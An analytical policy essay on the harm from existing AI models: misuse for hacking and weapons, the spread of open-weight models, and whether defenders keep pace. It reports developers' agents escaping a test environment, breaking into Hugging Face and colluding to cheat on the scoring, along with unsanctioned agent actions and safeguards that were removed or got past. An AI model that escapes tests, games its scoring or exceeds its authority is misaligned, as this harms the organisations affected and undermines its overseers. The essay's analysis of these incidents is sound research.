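The caution about existing techniques is sound, but attacks that use them are no less harmful. A hospital that loses its patient records through a stolen password suffers the same harm even though the method is old. If AI lets one person attack dozens of organisations at once, the total damage can grow a great deal without any new methods.

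AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, so CSIS's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" now looks too dismissive. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so how much an attack relies on AI is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

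### Weapons work

Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers attempts to use Claude to develop weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude, in place of human programmers, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had also built simulation tools that run without Claude, so banning its accounts did not take away everything it had gained.

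Anthropic describes five cases of scientists doing biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It does not claim that any of them meant harm and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. In one, filters blocked a bird flu researcher from using the stronger models for the sensitive work. The researcher turned to weaker models, and Anthropic judged the weaker models' help to be mainly clerical. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the proposed work aimed to weaken a virus.

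These cases don't measure how much the models helped trained biologists, but they show that some want the help enough to get around a company's regional restrictions. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Demand for a model's help with biology is therefore weak evidence of dangerous intent.

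### Developers' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) says the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

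Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had not applied the filters it uses on customers' requests. The incident proves that existing models can break into a real company, which tests on simulated networks could not do. But it is much weaker evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol would do for an ordinary customer.

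Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Malicious code that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

These accounts describe only runs that went wrong, so they can't show how often agents exceed their authority. UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, including runs without any, and found 19, all in just 10 runs (about 8% of the total). If the 19 actions had been scattered at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. The clustering suggests that something about particular runs, such as the task or an early decision, makes further overstepping more likely. However, an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily harmful, and a rate from one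 set of tests may not apply to everyday use.

Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing models' hacking abilities, told ChinaTalk that Meta and Irregular had also had similar incidents. He thinks standard precautions, such as stronger isolation and people watching the agents, would have prevented them, given the models' current abilities. If he is right, these incidents support rules on how developers test and use models internally. Limits on public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since it happened inside OpenAI and mostly involved a model with no planned release.

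A halt would probably make such accidents rarer, because developers would have fewer new models to test and more time to secure the tests they still ran. But customers would keep giving released agents long tasks and access to real systems, and some of those agents might overstep too. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published by Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", though that warning is about later models, not existing ones.

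### Why has there been no catastrophe?

None of these cases was a catastrophe. Sceptics can also point to ChinaTalk's observation that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has never happened. Perhaps existing models are less dangerous than the tests suggest.

The lack of recorded catastrophes is stronger evidence about older models than about newer ones, because older models have been available longer. If misuse of a model causes catastrophes at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). At one catastrophe a year, the chance of seeing none is 78% over the first three months but only 3% over three and a half years, which is roughly how long GPT-4 has existed.

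Someone who began by giving equal odds to an average of one catastrophe a year and to none at all should still give the first possibility a probability of about 44% after three months without a catastrophe, and about 3% after three and a half years. If the dangerous possibility is instead one catastrophe a decade, three and a half quiet years lower its probability only to about 41%, and that rate could easily be enough to justify restrictions. So even for older models, the record does not rule out rare catastrophes. For newer models, the early months are even less informative than this calculation implies, because attackers need time to learn what a model can do.

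Safeguards could also explain the record, which would fit the absence of known hacking with Fable and Mythos. The cases in Yemen and Mexico count against this explanation, because determined people got past the safeguards on other models. A better test will come if developers publish the weights of a model that can attack a whole network as well as Mythos Preview can. If serious attacks by people using that model then increase, safeguards were probably limiting such attacks before. A year or two of wide use without an increase would support the view that the danger is overstated.

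Under-reporting could hide many small and medium-sized incidents, but a power cut across a whole region would be hard to hide. Victims may keep quiet, and nobody monitors what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. Even the Hugging Face investigation was narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that the full extent of the break-in was outside their remit, and that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. People might still miss AI's part in a large incident, especially since, as CSIS points out, AI-written code and messages lack the personal habits that investigators use to identify attackers.

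A more convincing explanation is that few capable attackers want a catastrophe. The criminals in these cases wanted money, the spies wanted secrets, and neither would gain much from mass deaths. The people most willing to kill at random may lack the skill to use a model well or to do the physical work it can't do for them. If so, the sceptics are partly right, because the risk is lower than a model's abilities alone would suggest while few people want to use them to cause a catastrophe. But the risk would also depend on a small number of people, and any one of them could end a long quiet period. Failed or interrupted attempts would support this explanation, particularly if the attackers had relied on a model for most of the work.

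The record best supports the conclusion that released models already help people do serious but limited harm, and that nobody has yet shown them contributing to a catastrophe. The view that the danger is overstated explains the absence of catastrophes with one assumption, whereas those who consider the danger serious can always add another reason why the harm has not arrived yet. The overstatement view also fits the invented passwords, the bungled zero-day and the failed rocket test, but it fits badly with 14 break-ins by one activist and the theft of data from 200 organisations through a single company.

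Better records could narrow the disagreement. Totals of all serious attacks, with and without AI, would show whether models add to the harm or merely change how attackers work. For incidents involving agents, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. Saxe says no part of the American government tracks how attackers use AI, and he knows of no friendly government that does. Much of that use can't be observed directly, so he wants a new organisation to estimate it statistically. Until someone does this work, most of the numbers will come from companies that sell either the models or protection against them.

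## How existing capabilities spread through open weights, copying and theft

Nearly all the recorded attacks involved models that companies had released to ordinary customers. The strongest hacking abilities are still limited to a few companies and the partners they choose. How long that lasts depends on how these abilities can spread, and a halt in AI progress would close only some of the routes.

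An owner can publish a model's weights, or a thief can copy them. A rival can train an equally strong model, with less effort if it trains on the original's outputs (distillation). Someone can also use a model without permission, and without having its weights, through a stolen account or a partner's poorly guarded system (leaked access). The table shows which routes each kind of halt leaves open.

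| Route | Frontier halt | General halt | Complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | open | open | open |
| Training by rivals | open to followers | closed | closed |
| Distillation | open to followers | open only for existing models | closed |
| Theft of weights | open | open | open |
| Leaked access | open | open | open |

Controls on access would be much more valuable under a general halt than they are today. While rivals keep training, a company that withholds a dangerous model keeps its capabilities from spreading for some months. If nobody trained new models, rivals couldn't catch up by training their own. The public would have only today's open models and whatever fine-tuning could add to them until an owner published a stronger model or lost control of one.

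If frontier development halted, the leading models would stop improving while followers continued to advance, so the lag between them would become the time left until followers caught up. Past lags are only a rough guide to how long that would take. Until now, followers could learn from closed models stronger than the level they were trying to reach. After a halt, the strongest models available to learn from would be the ones they were trying to match, so catching up might take longer.

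### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

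That is a lenient standard. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The index also leaves out closed companies' unreleased models, which are often their best.

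*How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. But testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and poor hosting could make the models look weaker than they are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute tested two open Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

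The gap was larger on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

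AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's general index doesn't show the same trend, since its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average lag of three months. The two organisations measure different things, and neither result shows that open models will soon catch up.

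### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI's figures suggest, an equally capable one would appear between early August and early November 2026. Those dates have passed, so the forecast can be checked, although AISI warned that its figures might not apply to such a large jump in capability.

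The first serious candidate, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The early version of Mythos Preview had completed it three times and averaged 22 steps.

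Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it never reached the highest level, which Mythos Preview had reached on 21 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to write exploits, so their outputs would contain few good examples for training another model. If so, a closed model's refusals would slow the spread of its abilities as well as hindering its own users.

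Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, came closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos Preview had acquired its hacking ability without such training, so later developers may be able to reach the same skills more directly than the first one did.

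In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. They don't claim that it does so as often or as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous.

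Some independent evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment, published on 29 October, in which GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users. It turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best closed models in February, had nearly always failed to produce a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. The two experiments used different vulnerabilities and probably different budgets, so we cannot use them to rank the models precisely, but GLM-5.3 clearly has a practical ability that was rare at the start of the year.

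Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is more cautious. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Whether that period reaches Mythos Preview depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from the publication of the result in mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement.

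So an open model with the same kind of skill appeared within the predicted period, but the evidence that it matches Mythos Preview on the same tests is still weak. Restricting a model can give defenders time, but that benefit will probably fade gradually as open models learn to do the easier tasks first and then become more reliable at the harder ones.

Joshua Saxe, who earlier called for better statistics on how attackers use AI, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the comparison with Mythos Preview is a distraction, because most criminals are not held back by any single difficult task. A model that helps moderately with many tasks, and that they can run in private, could change their work more than a much more capable model whose owner monitors every request. The cases that Anthropic recorded partly support him, because those attackers did serious damage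 with ordinary Claude models. But the cases also suggest that attackers still found a monitored closed model worth using despite the risk of losing their accounts, although nobody can count how many others had already moved to private copies.

### How much worse a published model can be made

Testing an open model only as its developer published it can miss what it could do after someone else modifies it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference by fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for harm before its release. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

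Wallace and colleagues easily removed the safeguards with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On a set of questions about planning biological attacks, the original model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

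To improve gpt-oss at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. It improved on many tests but remained worse than experts at finding faults in procedures. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High danger level, on one test and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, the two were about equal, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 when R1 also had a browser.

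Training on 264 hacking puzzles achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could have been chance, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blame general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on a promising approach. Other methods, including better scaffolds, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical against a private copy of a program, but would probably alert the owners of a live system.

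Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from existing open models without advancing the frontier, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the study probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned it for harm and did not do the same to the rival open models. But they may have underestimated its absolute danger, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple.

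The result supports the sceptics' view that finished models have little untapped capability, at least for a model that already had extensive reinforcement learning. Removing refusals was the exception, and it made a large difference because the model already had the ability. But gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack, while some open models now can. AISI did not try to get the most out of GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A worst-case study of a current open model would be much more informative than the reassuring result from 2025.

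### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If anyone with the weights can train away a refusal, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering pre-training data gives open models protection that is hard to tamper with. An attacker would then have to train the model on the missing material, which takes more work than getting it to output what it has already learned.

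OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of those datasets. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is weak evidence about stricter filtering, though, because a model may learn nearly as much from half of a large dataset as from all of it.

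Even strict filtering can't stop a model with a search tool from looking up what its developer left out, or a user from pasting a scientific paper into the prompt. This matters in practice, because Wallace and colleagues found that browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in biology. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

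Filtering training data cannot make an existing model safe if the model was trained without it, because the developer has to filter the data before training. Under a general halt, filtering would protect people only by giving a reason to publish the existing models whose data had already been filtered.

### Why publication is permanent, and who can run the models

AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible" because the developer permanently gives up control over users. This loss of control matters most when the developer learns something new after publication.

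*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the model's weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment appeared about two months later. If GLM-5.3 had been a closed model, Z.ai could have responded by blocking the kind of request used in the experiment.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added protections, including training the model to refuse malicious tasks and systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring work only where somebody chooses to run them. Every copy of the model includes the trained refusals, but Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic chose the attacks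 and may have prepared its own models for them, but UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

The cost of hardware is an obstacle, though a smaller one than it first appears. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says that GLM-5.3 has a base model of 700 billion parameters, whereas *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 700 or 320 gigabytes, too much for the graphics memory of an ordinary gaming computer. An attacker using specialised server chips with 80 gigabytes each would need at least nine for the larger figure or four for the smaller, plus room for the text being processed.

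Few people own that much equipment, but many can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Governments could regulate hosting companies, which could monitor their customers and refuse some of them. A criminal group that buys its own server or steals access to somebody else's would avoid that control.

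Hardware requirements have also tended to fall. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Developers did this largely by training new, smaller models, so a general halt would mostly end the trend. People could still compress existing open models or distil stronger ones into small models that already exist. A frontier halt would let the trend continue up to the level of the frozen frontier.

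### What defenders and researchers gain from open models

Open models also help the people attackers target. An organisation can run one without sending confidential data to an outside company, adapt it to its own systems, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers, including AISI's, need the weights for some experiments on how models work. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so these benefits are as permanent as the risks.

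The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

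Delangue's point is strongest for defenders who can act quickly, such as Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team. Papadatos describes the hospital's position better. Neither point settles whether a company should publish its most dangerous model. GLM-5.2 was useful in an emergency even though it was much less capable than the best closed models, so defenders may get much of the benefit from open models that are a generation old.

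According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed companies should not control who gets them. Anthropic's limited release gave selected partners a head start, and Fasano and colleagues say those partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, which is a large benefit without publishing the model. But an attacker needs only one unchecked program, and a volunteer who maintains an obscure program used by thousands of companies may not be chosen as a partner.

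### Stolen weights and leaked access

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them just as if they had been published, but may keep them private. Fewer people could then misuse the model, but a thief able to rob a leading AI company is likely to be a state or a very capable criminal group. If the thief does share the weights, they can spread quickly, as those of Meta's LLaMA did after they leaked in 2023. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public, though a careful thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

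The size of the file gives the owner some protection. Copying 700 gigabytes takes about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the owner limited the machines holding the weights to sending out one megabyte a second, the same copy would take about eight days, leaving more time to notice it. An insider who could carry a storage drive out of the building would avoid the limit.

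A general halt would make theft more attractive. A stolen model now loses much of its value within a year, because better ones appear and open models catch up. During a halt, it would remain one of the best in the world, and a rival could not legally train its own model to match it. A government that wanted to keep existing abilities from spreading would therefore have to protect model weights better than companies need to now.

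Leaked access is easier to reverse. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor, even though Anthropic had restricted it to chosen partners. Some of the people in Anthropic's misuse report also used stolen access or an unauthorised reseller. In such cases the model stays on the company's servers, so the company can cut off their access and examine what they did. It cannot take back what they have already made, such as a working exploit, which runs without the model.

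Each additional partner adds accounts and contractors that might leak access. A company can limit itself to a few partners, which leaves out many defenders who could benefit from the model, or admit more and accept that some outsiders will probably get in.

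## Whether defences catch up when capabilities stand still

People threatened by a dangerous capability can prepare for it while it spreads. If models stopped improving, defenders would keep repairing software, replacing old equipment and learning what the models can do. The danger might then shrink without any restriction on who can use them. This is probably the best objection to the argument for restriction, because it accepts that existing models are dangerous and disputes only that they will remain so. Evidence from software supports the objection for organisations that can update their systems quickly, but much less for everyone else.

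### Adapting to a fixed capability

Most proposals for managing advanced AI try to change which capabilities developers build or who gets them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. It describes harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it reaches users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can adapt at the last three stages, by making the dangerous use harder or more costly so that it is avoided, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the wider effects.

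The running example is spear phishing, phishing tailored to one person. A company can avoid some of these attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training employees to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open its most sensitive files. It can prepare a remedy for theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust. For attacks on power or water supplies, the remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

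Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to restrictions, but they doubt that enough of it will happen on its own. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people became more careful, but also because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adaptation, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. A model often lacks the context to recognise a harmful request, but a spam filter or a browser warning can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the email. They therefore favour resilience (preparing to limit damage) over nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI). A society that relies on keeping a model secret will have little else to protect it if the weights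 leak. Defenders also need capable models to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

The point about leaks is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless while people build the other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the defences against phishing evolved over decades.

### Do defenders win in the long run?

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier expects the short term to be more dangerous, but he expects defenders to gain a lasting advantage after that. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox and has fixed them, so attackers cannot use them against an up-to-date browser. But Schneier thinks it is easier to find and exploit a flaw than to find and fix one, and many systems either cannot be patched or never are.

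Anthropic takes a similar view. Project Glasswing is its release of Mythos Preview to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that developers will eventually catch most such flaws before releasing a program, but warns of an interim period in which models find flaws quickly and people fix them slowly. According to daily.dev's summary, the company's April announcement also said the transition might favour attackers.

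Some of this optimism depends on further progress. Schneier expects defenders to win partly because models will keep getting better at writing secure software. Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI is only starting to train its models to write code more secure than any human could. He also hopes that models will prove mathematically that programs are secure. After a general halt, defenders would get no new models of this kind.

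Defenders would still have today's models, which are already useful. Brockman asked the public GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. But a simple website that its owner can change freely is close to the easiest possible case.

A complete halt would give defenders another advantage. A model with fixed abilities and a fixed budget can find only so many flaws in a given program. If the program's maintainers run the model first and repair what it finds, an attacker with the same model should find little left. This works only if different searches tend to find the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they do. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. That is a small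 number, though. Under a general halt, larger token budgets and better scaffolds would also uncover more of the old flaws.

### How quickly attackers can use a published fix

Fixing a software flaw can help attackers, at least for a while. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out the flaw, then attack everyone who has not yet updated. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

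In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster models can develop exploits for flaws that already have fixes. Anthropic published this study of its own models on 8 June. It covered 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, the models saw the change to the source code. For Windows, they had only the finished program files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. The models had no internet access.

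A model first had to write a program that triggered the flaw and caused a crash, then turn the crash into a working exploit. In Firefox, the exploit had to read a secret file that code from a web page should never be able to reach. In Windows, it had to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The table shows the main results.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
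| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to trigger all of these flaws | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and used the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to run many attempts at once to match these times. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Causing the 18 Windows crashes had cost only about $2,200.

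The public models did much worse, even though Anthropic had turned off their safeguards. Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. No public model produced a Windows exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close several times. An ordinary customer in June would therefore have had to get past the safeguards, and even then would have had only a fraction of Mythos Preview's success. By October that protection had weakened, because Epoch AI had used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits.

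Anthropic sells security tools, so it benefits if customers worry about slow patching. But most of the grading was automated, which left little room for generous marks. For example, a Firefox exploit had to work on the old version and fail on the repaired one. The Windows flaws were also newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

The bigger limitation is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. An attacker would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues tested one component of Firefox on its own, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The study shows that models have made writing exploits, one of the slowest steps, fast and cheap, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed as a result.

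One result suggests that defenders may be fixing flaws in the wrong order. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. An organisation that uses these ratings to decide which fixes can wait may leave itself open to attacks that only a few human experts could have managed before.

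### How long fixes take to reach users

For the Firefox flaws in the study, a median of 19 days passed between Mozilla publishing a fix in its source code and releasing a browser that contained it. Microsoft publishes its repaired files and its update on the same day, but the update still takes time to reach computers. Windows Autopatch, which updates an organisation's computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. A model that writes an exploit in less than a day can easily finish before most users have the fix.

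Software makers can shorten these delays. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes become public at random times between releases, the average wait for the next release falls from about 15 days to 3.5. Attackers would have far less time to find victims, but would still have days to use an exploit that took hours to write.

Firefox and Autopatch are also among the fastest cases. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed fixes at least once a month. In most industries, organisations installed them quarterly or less often. About half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half worried about stopping the equipment. Some older systems will never receive a fix because their makers no longer support them.

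Fast patching cannot protect people from attacks that begin before a patch exists. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) identified 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. For 29% of them, exploitation began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, compared with 24% the year before. VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws, uses that day as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a problem. Against flaws exploited this early, defenders need protections that work without a specific fix, such as limiting what an intruder can reach.

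IAPS also reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The last figure may exaggerate the drop. If the average groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 group can include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly, because any slower exploitation has not happened yet.

### Repairs since Project Glasswing began

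By April 2026, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic has since published regular counts for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the number of reports and fixes as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which cover all its models.

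| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, so they were catching up by that measure. But the number still unfixed tripled, because Anthropic sent almost seven new reports for every fix. As a share of all the possible flaws the models had found, which was the measure used in April, fixes had reached only 1.7%.

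The bottleneck is the people who have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a repair. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can go much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release were more than 20 times its monthly average. The dashboard leaves out such repairs, so it makes defenders as a whole look slower than they are.

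The unfixed flaws are also less alarming than the total suggests. Garrity, of VulnCheck, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also noted that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard showed 421. Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data.

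Garrity's other main criticism is weaker. He doubted that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real, partly because Anthropic had withdrawn more ledger entries than maintainers had fixed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean a false alarm.

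A fix in Anthropic's count protects people only once they install it. Brinqa, a security company, reports that Microsoft's monthly updates grew from 167 fixes in April to 966 in September. Attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a burst of fixes may make people who patch slowly less safe for a time, while it makes everyone else safer.

### Have attackers taken advantage?

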